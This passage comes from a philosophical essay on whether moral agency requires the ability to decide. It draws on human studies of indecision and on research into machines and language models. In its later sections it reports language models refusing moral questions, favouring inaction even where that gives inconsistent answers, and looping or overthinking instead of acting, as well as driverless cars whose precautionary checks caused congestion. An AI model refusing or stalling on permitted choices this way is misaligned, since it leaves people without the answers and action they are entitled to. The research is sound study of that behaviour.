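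The hurried students took less than three seconds on average to answer. Three of the 33 missed the deadline on one dilemma each, so the group answered 327 of 330 in time. However, they had spent about 27 seconds reading each dilemma before the countdown began, and some had probably made up their minds by then.

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Each person faced four dilemmas. One group had 35 seconds to answer each one, and the other had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group approved of the sacrifice 48.6% of the time and the other group 45.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In one dilemma, the only way to save five workmen from a runaway trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. 25% of the hurried group approved of pushing the stranger, compared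 with 15% of the other group, which is the opposite of what Greene's model predicts.

The published percentages imply that, for each dilemma, about 20 of the 543 people in the hurried group (nearly 4%) gave no answer, while almost everyone in the group that had to wait answered. The people in the hurried group who gave no answer most likely ran out of time, perhaps because they were still reading.

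In all these dilemmas people judge what is right, so the results measure judgments rather than decisions. But Tinghög and colleagues also had the same volunteers decide whether to keep a small sum of money or give it to a charity such as UNICEF. Each person knew that one of the choices involving money, picked at random, would count for real. People with seven seconds to choose gave the money away 44.1% of the time, and those who had to wait seven seconds before choosing gave it away 46.3% of the time, which is again no significant difference. The percentages imply that nearly everyone in the hurried group chose in time.

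Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Intuitive Greater Good*, had people judge each dilemma twice, first against a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, and then with no time limit. Most of those who approved of the sacrifice after thinking it over had already approved of it under pressure. The analysis excluded answers that missed the first deadline.

*Intuitive deontology?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 731 results from 139 studies, found a small effect in the direction Greene's model predicts. The odds of rejecting the sacrifice were 1.18 times as high when people relied on intuition. If half of people reject it after reflection, about 54% would reject it intuitively. This estimate combines studies that encouraged intuition in many ways, not only with deadlines. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the effect of time pressure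 may also depend on how impulsive a person is.

The researchers were studying which answers people give, so missed deadlines were mostly a nuisance to them. For the decision condition, the rate of missed deadlines is the most interesting result, and it was between 1% and 4% for the dilemmas in the two experiments where it can be calculated. Some of the people who missed the deadline may have just looked away. On the other hand, the task was very easy for a moral task, with two buttons and no real victim. If the dilemmas had been real, the three students in Basel would have failed the strict version of the decision condition, but nobody would conclude from a missed button press that they were not moral agents.

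### Commanders who go on deliberating

Experienced people can also get stuck when far more is at stake. Power and Alison (2019), in *Decision inertia in critical incidents*, describe how people in charge of a disaster response or a police operation can loop between assessing the situation, thinking of options and comparing them until the chance to act has gone. They call this decision inertia. People affected by it go over the same options repeatedly without useful new information. They are motivated to act and know that the situation will get worse if they don't, but every option looks bad, and thinking about the possible consequences keeps them deliberating.

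Inertia is easy to confuse with other kinds of inaction. *Virtue, choice, and storytelling* (May, Palace and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from decision avoidance, in which someone defers or ignores a choice, and from omission bias, in which someone favours inaction to avoid responsibility. A person who deliberately puts off a choice or prefers to do nothing has still made a decision, whereas the inert commander has not.

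In the accumulation model, noise eventually ends every deliberation, so it isn't obvious how anyone could loop for an hour. High stakes might partly explain it, by making a commander demand more evidence. When there is no drift, the mean decision time is a²/s², so a commander who demands ten times as much evidence takes a hundred times as long. A commander who keeps restarting the comparison would also be very slow. Both explanations are speculative.

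Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, looked for inertia in a two-day training exercise with 194 experienced responders from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services. In the scenario, two aeroplanes had crashed over a city, one hitting a block of flats and the other a power station, and the smoke might have been toxic. Each agency worked in its own room, with its senior commanders together in another, and they exchanged written messages through a control room. Senders labelled each message as seeking information, a decision or an action. The average agency sent about 56 messages seeking information, 30 seeking a decision and 16 seeking an action.

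Five outside experts then picked out six issues that the agencies needed to settle together. Alison and colleagues checked each issue for three obstacles: no deadline, more than two agencies involved, and no clear direction from the senior commanders. Two issues, sharing out resources and sorting casualties, had all three. On both, most messages concerned the sender's own agency, and most of them sought information. The police's handover of control to the local authority involved only those two agencies and had clear direction from the senior commanders. Fourteen of the 18 messages about it concerned coordination with other agencies, and they were mostly about taking action. With only six issues to compare, the link between obstacles and messages was not statistically significant.

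The exercise is weaker evidence of indecision than it appears. Alison and colleagues count a decision as failed when nobody carries out the action, so their measure doesn't separate deciding from acting. A fire commander might have decided at once to order more foam and then waited hours for a reply. The researchers also concede that people may have thought the message system was mainly for asking questions. And a group can fail to reach a joint decision even when every member has privately made up their mind. Some of these responders were probably undecided and others were slow or badly coordinated, but we can't tell from the message logs which were which.

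The study treats the inaction as a problem of leadership and communication among competent professionals. It doesn't suggest that the responders who failed to act were not moral agents.

One of the obstacles was the lack of a deadline. Passamonti's operator has a deadline, which may help him. According to research that Alison and colleagues review, people under time pressure consider fewer options and are more likely to act, though they don't always act more accurately.

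### What commanders report about real incidents

Real emergencies involve pressures that an exercise can't reproduce, such as the fear of losing one's job. For *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison (2017) interviewed 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders, each with at least 15 years of service. They asked each commander to describe a difficult decision from a real incident, such as a riot, a collapsed building or a hostage-taking.

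The commanders wanted to save lives but also to avoid making matters worse, and these aims often conflicted. For instance, a commander might have to risk losing a rescue team in an unstable building to have a chance of saving the people inside. The commanders imagined what could go wrong either way, which delayed their choice. They also worried about the consequences for themselves, including criticism from colleagues and legal trouble. One police officer pointed out that other people can spend years in comfortable surroundings picking apart a single decision.

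In some of the cases they described, commanders did decide, but too late. Another police commander recalled feeling helpless because "by the time you've made a decision about something the circumstances have changed". This commander kept making decisions, but the orders reached people on the ground too late. In other cases commanders chose to be cautious, as when a fire commander preferred to bring a casualty out by a method known to be safer. Several did say they were undecided for a time. They also felt that time was passing faster than it was, which could make a commander decide too early as well as too late.

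Power and Alison asked commanders about decisions they had made, so the interviews are better evidence about delayed decisions than about decisions never made. The commanders thought experience and a sense of responsibility had helped them overcome hesitation. One police commander had never had enough information at an incident, and thought commanders have to trust their own judgment. The commanders' fear of blame makes sense only if they remain responsible agents even when they hesitate.

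May and colleagues tested one way of reducing inertia. They put 119 people, only six of whom had any experience of emergency decisions, in charge of the response to a simulated terrorist attack. A suicide bomber threatened to kill four hostages if anyone tried to rescue them, and helping an injured woman nearby might leave no time to save the hostages. Some participants read only that their job was to save as many people as possible. Others also read that it is not always possible to save everyone, and that saving a few may be better than risking everyone. The second group showed less inertia. Perhaps some people in the first group were stuck looking for an option that saved everybody. Participants who said they tend to rely on intuition and feeling showed more inertia, which is surprising if one thinks of intuition as decisive.

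Soldiers face similar choices. *Conflict* (2019), by Neil Shortland, Laurence Alison and Joseph Moran, discusses soldiers' own accounts of decisions in which every option looked bad. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, for example, the soldier on guard may be unable to tell whether the driver is an attacker or a frightened father. If he hasn't fired by the time the car arrives, he may have decided to hold fire, decided to wait for a clearer sign, or still been comparing the options. An inquiry would hold him answerable in any case, so it would want to know which of these had happened.

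### Freezing in emergencies

Some people freeze in an emergency. In *Why People 'Freeze' in an Emergency*, Leach (2004) drew on accounts by survivors and witnesses of disasters. He argued that people need several seconds to work out a new response even in good conditions, and that they may not have that long on a burning aircraft or a sinking ship. Someone who has practised a response can retrieve it much more quickly. On this account, the passenger who freezes has not reached a decision, because the brain has not produced a plan in time.

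Freezing can also happen after a decision. Under extreme threat, some people are temporarily unable to move or call out, which psychologists call tonic immobility. A person in this state may have already decided to run. Not running is then a failure to act, so it doesn't count against the decision condition, although a bystander could not tell it apart from indecision.

People generally don't blame a passenger who freezes in a smoke-filled cabin for failing to help a neighbour, but they still expect that passenger to keep promises and tell the truth the following week. An airline might be less forgiving of a pilot who froze, since pilots train for emergencies. It might stop the pilot from flying, but that would be a judgment about the pilot's fitness for the job. Similarly, if Passamonti's drone hesitates, it may be unfit to carry weapons whether or not it is a moral agent.

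### Patients who cannot settle small choices

*Descartes' Error* (1994), by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, describes patients whose deliberation seemed to have no natural end. One, whom Damasio called Elliot, had lost tissue at the front of his brain because of a tumour. His intelligence was normal, but he could spend a whole afternoon at work considering whether to sort some papers by date, size or relevance. In the laboratory, Elliot did well on tests of reasoning about moral dilemmas and of finding ways to handle awkward social situations. After listing many good options in one of these tests, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

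Another patient with similar damage could act well in danger and still get stuck on a trivial choice. He drove calmly and safely over an icy road on which other drivers had braked and skidded. Later, when he had to choose between two dates for his next appointment, he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio finally suggested the second date, and the patient agreed immediately.

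These patients were undecided even though they were not waiting for anything, and the man with the diary might have continued much longer if nobody had interrupted. Elliot's test results also show that a person can work out what would be reasonable and still not settle on it. Damasio proposes that feelings normally rule out most options before people reason about them, and that brain damage had weakened this process, though other researchers dispute the details.

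People also disagreed about whether Elliot was responsible for his failures. Several professionals who assessed him found his abilities intact and held him responsible, thinking he was lazy or pretending. Damasio thought that Elliot's free will had been compromised. Damasio's view is probably the best human evidence for the decision condition, because it rested partly on how Elliot made decisions. But Elliot also made many disastrous decisions. For example, he lost his savings in a business venture that his friends had advised against. Indecision was therefore only part of the reason for Damasio's view. Damasio also questioned only how freely Elliot chose, and did not say that he was no longer a moral agent.

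Milder clinical indecision is very common. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists indecisiveness as a symptom of major depression. A depressed man may spend a morning unable to decide whether to answer a letter. His friends may excuse him for not answering, but they usually still regard him as someone with duties, and many people with depression feel their duties too strongly.

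### People who prefer to toss a coin

People who seem indecisive have sometimes decided how the choice should be made. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2021) asked people in an online survey which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Some participants had to name a patient, while others could ask for a coin toss instead. The researchers compared mathematical models of why people might decline to choose. For example, the patients may seem too similar, or each may have a stronger claim in a different respect, as when one is younger and the other has more children to support.

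McElfresh and colleagues call this indecision, but someone who asks for a coin toss has decided what to do. One of the patients gets the kidney without delay, by a method the person may think is fairer than favouring either. A participant who stared at the screen until the survey timed out would be undecided, and in a real hospital the kidney might then go to waste. The researchers wanted AI systems that learn from people's moral preferences to take account of answers like the coin toss, so they treated a refusal to pick a patient as part of someone's moral outlook.

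Offering a third option can also prevent a failure to decide. A drone operator who may hand a hard case to a colleague, or follow a rule to abort when in doubt, can settle the matter without working out which option is best. Passamonti's drone has no such option while it is checking its commitments, but an engineer could change this part of its design.

### The operator in the drone's place

None of this evidence comes from people operating armed drones, so it can't show how often they would fail to decide. An operator has some advantages over the commanders who got stuck, including a firm deadline and a clear chain of command. But he also faces the problem that troubled them most, since civilians may die if he lets the strike go ahead and soldiers may die if he stops it. He would probably decide in time in most cases, but the evidence gives no reason to believe he always would, since experienced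 commanders report hesitating over similar choices.

If Passamonti means a well-trained operator who does decide in time, his example compares a person who succeeds with a machine that gets stuck only because he supposes it does. Such operators surely exist, but we could equally well imagine a drone that decides in time and an operator who is still undecided when the missile hits.

He could also reply that an operator who freezes still has the general power to decide and merely failed to use it. This is a natural view of the passenger in the smoke-filled cabin, who makes decisions every day. But a drone that had settled a thousand earlier cases would have a similar record, so one endless deliberation would not show that it lacked this power either.

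## How artificial agents are made to decide, and how reliably they do

Passamonti's drone is imaginary, but engineers have been building machines that choose under deadlines for decades. They rarely let such a machine deliberate without a time limit. They have several methods of producing an outcome when time runs short, which differ in how much that outcome depends on the machine's own reasoning.

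### Stopping with an answer in hand

The simplest method is a cut-off, which for language models is usually a maximum number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. Like the drone's step counter, this limit can end deliberation without a decision. For example, a model might reach the limit while still comparing two medical treatments, and so recommend neither.

An anytime algorithm avoids this problem by always keeping the best answer it has found so far. The computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the name in 1988. Suppose the rescue robot at the flooded house has twenty possible actions, which combine into far too many plans to compare. It can start with an obvious plan, such as throwing the rope, then keep searching and replace that plan whenever it finds a better one. If the water reaches the window after four seconds, the robot acts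 on the plan it has then. That plan probably isn't the best possible, but by the robot's own estimates it is at least as good as the first.

Some algorithms give a useful answer only if their time limit is set in advance, because they organise their work around it. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 that a designer can make any such algorithm interruptible. The machine runs it repeatedly with limits of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on, and keeps the latest finished answer. The worst time for an interruption is just before a run ends. If the 8-second run is about to end, the machine has used almost 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, and its latest finished answer comes from the 4-second run. That run took a little over a quarter of the total time, and after the first run this fraction never falls below a quarter. During the first second the machine has no answer, so the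 designer has to supply one.

### Deciding whether to go on thinking

A machine can also work out whether more thought is worth the delay. Suppose the robot estimates that throwing the rope would succeed 60% of the time. The raft would succeed either 90% or 20% of the time, depending on the current, and the robot considers the two rates equally likely. That averages 55%, so the robot would throw the rope if it had to act now.

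The robot could instead spend ten seconds simulating the current. Half the time it would learn that the raft is the 90% option and use it, and half the time it would go back to the rope. Its average chance of success would then be

½ × 90% + ½ × 60% = 75%

which is 15 percentage points better than acting at once. If each second of delay costs one point, because the swimmer is tiring, the simulation costs ten points and is worth running. If each second costs two points, it costs 20, and the robot should throw the rope immediately. The general rule is to go on thinking only if

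(expected value of the best option after thinking) − (value of the best option now) > cost of the delay

Thinking that can't change the choice has no value under this rule. If the simulation could only show that the raft's chance of success was 50% or 20%, the robot would throw the rope either way, so it should skip the simulation.

The rule also limits how long the robot thinks. Starting from 60%, it can gain at most 40 points. If each second of delay subtracts a point, the robot continues only while it expects each second of thought to add more than a point, so it thinks for less than 40 seconds on average. A particular deliberation could last longer. Estimating how much a simulation would help also takes time, and a robot that deliberated at length about whether to deliberate would be no better off than the drone. Designers therefore use a quick, fixed method for this estimate.

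A machine that follows the rule above, and knows that two options are nearly equal in value, picks one straight away because it has almost nothing to gain by comparing them. People often spend their time differently. In the accumulation model of quick choices, a viewer with fixed bounds takes longest over closely matched options. Damasio's patient, who spent half an hour comparing two possible appointment dates, would have done better to follow the machine's rule.

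### Breaking ties at random

Sometimes an agent's reasons favour two incompatible courses of action and nothing ranks one above the other. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed an agent that picks at random in such cases. Their example is a simple simulated world in which the agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent would push anyone on the bridge into the water if it moved onto their square.

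The agent has two moral rules. If someone is on the bridge, it should wait, and if someone is drowning, it should rescue them. It may also rank these rules. Suppose someone is drowning and another person is on the bridge between them and the agent. If rescuing outranks waiting, the agent goes to the rescue. If it has no ranking, waiting and rescuing are both acceptable, so it picks one at random and takes only actions that fit that choice. The program finds the acceptable sets of rules by checking every combination. This search always ends, but it could be slow if there are many rules.

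The design also prevents the kind of loop that trapped the drone with three made-up commitments, because Baum and colleagues require the ranking to be a strict partial order, which cannot be circular. Without its circular ranking, that drone would have two acceptable courses, striking and holding fire, and would choose one at random. It would no longer be stuck, though few people would want a random choice to determine whether civilians die. A designer would also have to make the agent keep to its choice. If an agent chose again at every step, it could set off towards the drowning person, stop to wait, and set off again until it was too late.

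The random choice need not be permanent. After the agent has acted, a "moral judge", usually a person, can tell it what it should have done and why, and the agent adds a rule or a ranking. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version. She points out that an agent that has not yet learned the rule about rescue will keep delivering its package while someone drowns. To a bystander, this would look just like the woman at the pond, but the agent isn't undecided, because the question of whether to help has not come up for it.

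### Keeping to the plan, stopping or asking

Many machines have a default action that needs no new choice. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates rescue vehicles that follow orders by default but may depart from them for moral reasons. In one example, a user orders a vehicle to rescue John, and on the way it comes near another victim, Sheila. One version of the vehicle scores situations by adding 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracting 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and danger. It diverts to Sheila only if the score just after picking her up would be higher than the current score. It would be, so the vehicle diverts, and John dies before it can reach him. His death isn't counted because the comparison covers only the period until Sheila is on board. A "dutiful" version also checks that a detour would leave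 enough time to save John. It rescues him first and then picks up a third victim, Max.

Each check covers only the nearby victims or the actions available at the next step, so these vehicles don't deliberate forever. If a check finds nothing better, the vehicle carries on with its orders. Passamonti's drone does the same, but this is much less dangerous when the order is to rescue someone.

Designers can instead choose a default for its safety. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks everything an AI system is about to output. If the filter rejects an output, the system gives a harmless one that its designers approved in advance. This works only if the system produces an output for the filter to check, so a system that never finishes computing needs a cut-off as well.

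The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that complete an engagement within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

A drone that followed this rule would not strike just because an old order still stood. But the drone or another system must first detect that it cannot complete the engagement as intended, and a drone that is still deliberating may never reach that conclusion. The designers would therefore need a separate timer that treats a long delay without a decision as inability. Ending the engagement can also do harm, as it would in the case of the lorry full of explosives. Asking an operator passes the choice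 to a person, who may also hesitate or have too many other requests to answer.

That last problem affected Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

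A queue like this can grow quickly. In a made-up example where staff can answer 60 requests a minute, nobody waits long if 50 arrive each minute, but if 90 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits five minutes. Handing over hard cases therefore works best when they are rare and unconnected, unlike those caused by a power cut, which makes every junction a hard case at the same time.

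A car waiting for confirmation resembles Magic Johnson holding the ball, because it has settled on staying where it is for now. But neither the car nor the staff has yet decided whether it should cross. Waiting is also less safe than it looks, since a stationary car can block an ambulance.

### Language models that keep thinking

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. Sometimes they repeat themselves instead of finishing. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis and colleagues, 2025) found that open reasoning models often did this at low "temperature", a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Larger models looped less. Small models trained to imitate a larger one looped often, even when the larger one rarely did. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the reasoning model R1, advised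 users to set its temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to avoid endless repetition. Randomness helps these models finish, much as noise helps in the accumulation model.

A model can also think for too long without repeating itself. Cuadron and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied 4,018 attempts by language models to fix faults in real software, where a model can read files, run programs and see what happens. Some models kept planning instead of acting, which the researchers called analysis paralysis. Others took several actions at once without waiting for the results, or gave up because they predicted failure. Reasoning models overthought more than other models, and attempts with more overthinking succeeded less often.

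In one comparison, OpenAI's o1 solved 21% of the problems on its low-effort setting and 29% on its high-effort setting, which cost more than three times as much. Making two low-effort attempts and keeping the one with less overthinking solved 27% and cost 43% less than high effort. Analysis paralysis looks a lot like decision inertia in emergency commanders, since both involve deliberating instead of getting new information. Giving up early is different, because a model that stops trying has decided what to do.

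Questions with no answer can also prolong thinking. For example, nobody can work out a customer's change from a ten-pound note without knowing how much the customer spent. *Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan et al., 2025) tested models on questions like this, with necessary information removed. Reasoning models wrote far longer responses to these than to complete questions, while models not trained to reason usually gave short answers pointing out that something was missing. The reasoning models lacked the ability to notice that more thought would not help, which the rule about the value of further thinking is meant to provide.

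These experiments used technical tasks and models from early 2025 or before, and later models may loop and overthink much less. They show that language models can fail to finish, but not how often a current model would do so on a moral question.

### Refusals and missing answers

Language models sometimes decline to answer moral questions. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas that people had answered in earlier studies. Occasionally a model refused on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences and cannot make decisions. The researchers then asked it to choose one of the available options and used the answer it gave. So these refusals did not show that the model was unable to choose. They may reflect a policy its developers trained into it.

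Models nearly always answer when their instructions forbid refusal. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 dilemmas, each in two versions, and told them to answer only "yes" or "no" without refusing or hedging. Six models gave a readable answer to every question. At least one version went without a readable answer in three dilemmas (1.4%) for Qwen3.5-9B and in eleven (5%) for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These rates are close to the 1–4% of answers missed in the experiments on people under time pressure. However, only the people had a deadline, and an unreadable answer may be a formatting error rather than a failure to choose.

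A model's yes-or-no answer can also be a poor guide to what it would settle on. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas with ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to "do you approve?" whenever it answers "no" to "do you oppose?", but the models often did not. Huang varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and their labels to find out why. The largest biases came almost entirely from the answer words and their positions.

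When the models instead stated their decisions in free text and another model recorded their choices, the results were much clearer. Recording models from two different families agreed on 99.3% of the texts that both scored, and they never recorded opposite choices. The recorded choices also matched a separate measure of each model's views fairly closely. So a model that seems indecisive may only be reacting to the form of the question.

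### Who gets the kidney

In the first part of the kidney survey by McElfresh and colleagues, 62 people answered 15 questions each and asked for a coin toss 275 times, or in about 30% of their answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of choice to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They described each patient by age, drinking habits and number of dependent children, and put 14 choices to each model 60 times.

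The models hardly ever chose a coin toss. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the others, but still much less often than people. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin-toss option with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Some models' answers changed a little with the wording, but none became as indecisive as people.

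When a toss wasn't available, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models with reported figures did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair because the 17% mostly reflects disagreement between people, and one person who answered the same question 60 times would probably vary much less. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using a single model would get that model's answer every time, so its decisions would not reflect the disagreement among people.

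They then trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices that 132 people had made. Before the training, none of these models had chosen a coin toss. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had named a patient, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted a toss.

If asking for a coin toss counts as a decision, then both the people and the models in these studies decided almost every time, and the models asked for a toss less often. Asking so rarely may still be a fault, since a doctor who never found two patients' claims equal would seem overconfident, though not indecisive.

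All nine models came out in 2024 or 2025 and now have successors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest, was the most consistent. Swapping the two patients' positions never changed its preference, but changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's in 36% of cases.

### The pull towards inaction

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates another bias with two questions about the same situation, in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The first is "Do you leave the call to help?" and the second is "Do you stay on the call instead of helping?" Answering "no" to both is inconsistent.

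Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared the moral decisions of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with those of people. In the first study, 285 Americans and the models answered 22 dilemmas. Where saving more people meant breaking a moral rule, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse a model's advice. A third study found both biases in the models' answers to everyday problems from an internet forum. Cheung and colleagues traced the biases to fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers turn a model into a helpful chatbot, because models without this stage did not show them in the same way.

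Lee and colleagues tested for the bias towards inaction on a larger scale. In one of their dilemmas, a driver has hit a deer and left it in pain on the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other, so it has consistently favoured leaving things as they are rather than a particular outcome for the deer.

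They tested eight models and then five more. Results for some of them, as percentages of the dilemmas, were:

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
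| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-4o, from 2024, favoured inaction least, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6, both from 2025, favoured it three or four times as often. Model size mattered more. In each of the three families where Lee and colleagues compared a small model with a larger one, the larger one favoured inaction less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the small model and 11% in the larger one. A model that rarely favours inaction can still have the opposite fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash intervened in both versions of more than a fifth of the dilemmas.

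The dilemmas were unusually hard. Lee and colleagues had a model answer 657 dilemmas from the standpoints of five ethical theories, and kept the 218 in which at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The five additional models had an average rate of inaction of 16.6% on the selected dilemmas, but 7.5% on a random sample of all 657. Lee and colleagues did not test people on the same dilemmas, so the study can't show whether these models are more biased than people.

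Thinking longer sometimes made the bias worse. When the original eight models answered straight away, they chose inaction in both versions of 30% of the dilemmas on average. Asking them to think step by step first reduced this to 14%, but raised the share in which they chose action both times from 6% to 14%. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it increased inaction in both versions to 40%. Asking them to imagine the situation with the default reversed, which might seem designed to expose the inconsistency, increased it to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that when models start with a cautious answer, their extra reasoning tends to defend it.

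Huang's results also give reason to doubt that the newest models have overcome such biases. Several of them appeared nearly unbiased when Huang only reversed the question. The fuller test showed that they strongly favored one of the two verdicts, whichever word or position stood for it, and that other effects had hidden this preference.

### When a forced answer is a decision

A token limit can force a decision as well as prevent one. Some systems stop the model's reasoning at the limit and make it answer immediately, based on the reasoning it has done so far. This seems to be as much a decision as when a student presses "no" just before an eight-second countdown runs out. The model and the student might both have answered differently with more time.

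A coin toss can also settle what to do. The agent on the bridge uses its moral rules to reject some actions, finds two acceptable courses and picks one at random. The decision is still the agent's, even though a random number generator produced the result, because the agent's reasons determined which courses were in the draw and it acts on the result. If the randomness meant that the agent had not decided, then people who toss a coin for the kidney and abide by the result would not have decided either.

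Defaults are harder to classify. Some trains have a handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. If the driver faints, the train stops safely, but the driver did not decide to stop. A driver who brakes because of a rule to stop when in doubt has decided, even if the railway company wrote the rule. An external clock that aborts a drone's strike when the drone takes too long to decide works like the handle. It makes the drone's failure to decide safer, but the drone still hasn't decided to abort.

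If the drone aborts because its own reasoning takes into account that time is short and the situation unclear, it is more like the driver who brakes when in doubt. The difference can be hard to see in a program, because an engineer could put the same rule inside the drone's reasoning or outside it. One useful test is whether anything the drone has learned could outweigh the rule. If it would normally abort when in doubt, but would strike if the lorry were about to reach the market, then aborting is one of the options it weighs. Aborting is not the drone's decision if the clock stops the strike whatever the drone has worked out.

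Language models that favour inaction raise a similar question. A model that answers "no" to both questions about the deer has still answered them, and a robot that acted on those answers would have settled what to do. One such pair of answers is weak evidence about how the model reached them. But if a model answered "no" whatever the facts were, its results would be the same as those of a device that never did anything, and it would be doubtful that the model's deliberation was deciding anything.

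## Whether deciding is part of what it is to be an agent

Every moral agent is an agent, so if being an agent requires being able to decide, being a moral agent does too. This would be a better argument for the decision condition than any Passamonti gives. Two well-known accounts of agency come close to providing such an argument, one based on what it takes to act and the other on what it takes to have a will of one's own.

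### Acting as one

Surgeons sometimes cut the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of a patient's brain. In certain experiments the halves then work separately, and each seems unaware of what the other is doing. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, asks us to imagine that the halves disagree about what to do, and that each simply sends its own orders to the limbs. The two sides of the body then try to do different things, and neither half gets what it wants. They have to agree somehow, because they have only one body to act with. Korsgaard thinks this practical need is what makes someone a single agent at any moment, and that no deeper fact, such as having a soul, is required. (Real patients nearly always cope. If one half turns the neck to look at something, the other half feels the tug and looks too.)

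She finds a second source of unity in how people deliberate. Someone with two conflicting desires thinks of herself as something over and above both, which chooses between them for a reason, rather than waiting to see which is stronger. To choose this way, she needs a principle, or at least a way of choosing, that she regards as her own.

Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, distinguishes actions from mere events. On the view she finds in Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different roles in a person, like the offices in a state, rather than being rival forces fighting for control. A movement is the person's action if it comes from this whole arrangement. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of her 2009 book *Self-Constitution*, illustrates the idea with Canada. When the foreign minister demands that Iran stop developing nuclear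 technology, Canada is making the demand, because its constitution gives the minister that role. A Canadian pundit who demands the same thing speaks only for himself.

On this account, the woman at the pond still comparing her options is not acting with respect to the child. She has taken up the standpoint of a chooser but hasn't chosen, so nothing she does about the child can come from her as a whole. But a woman who coldly decides to stand still is acting because, as Korsgaard writes in the 2009 book, "choosing not to act makes not acting a kind of action".

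Korsgaard uses that remark to argue that people can't avoid acting, since whatever they choose will be an action. Endless deliberation looks like an exception because it never produces a choice. She could reply that thinking, which she lists among our conscious activities, is also something a person does. The undecided woman would then be an agent who is thinking, although she is doing nothing about the child.

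Korsgaard's view doesn't support the much stronger conclusion that the woman isn't an agent at all. She compares actions to houses. A house is supposed to keep out the weather, but one with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one. It stops being a house only when it fails almost completely. Similarly, she allows that people can be more or less unified and their actions more or less defective. Only a being with no way of choosing among its impulses would be what she calls a "mere heap" of them. An agent that deliberates forever about one question but settles others still has a way of choosing, so it is far from being a mere heap.

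### Whether agents have to be unified

The critical notice raises a doubt about the whole approach, which is that unity may be a good quality for an agent to have, like agility or imagination, without being part of what an agent is. The word "unity" also covers several things. A republic deliberately divides power among its institutions, and nobody thinks its constitution is defective for that reason.

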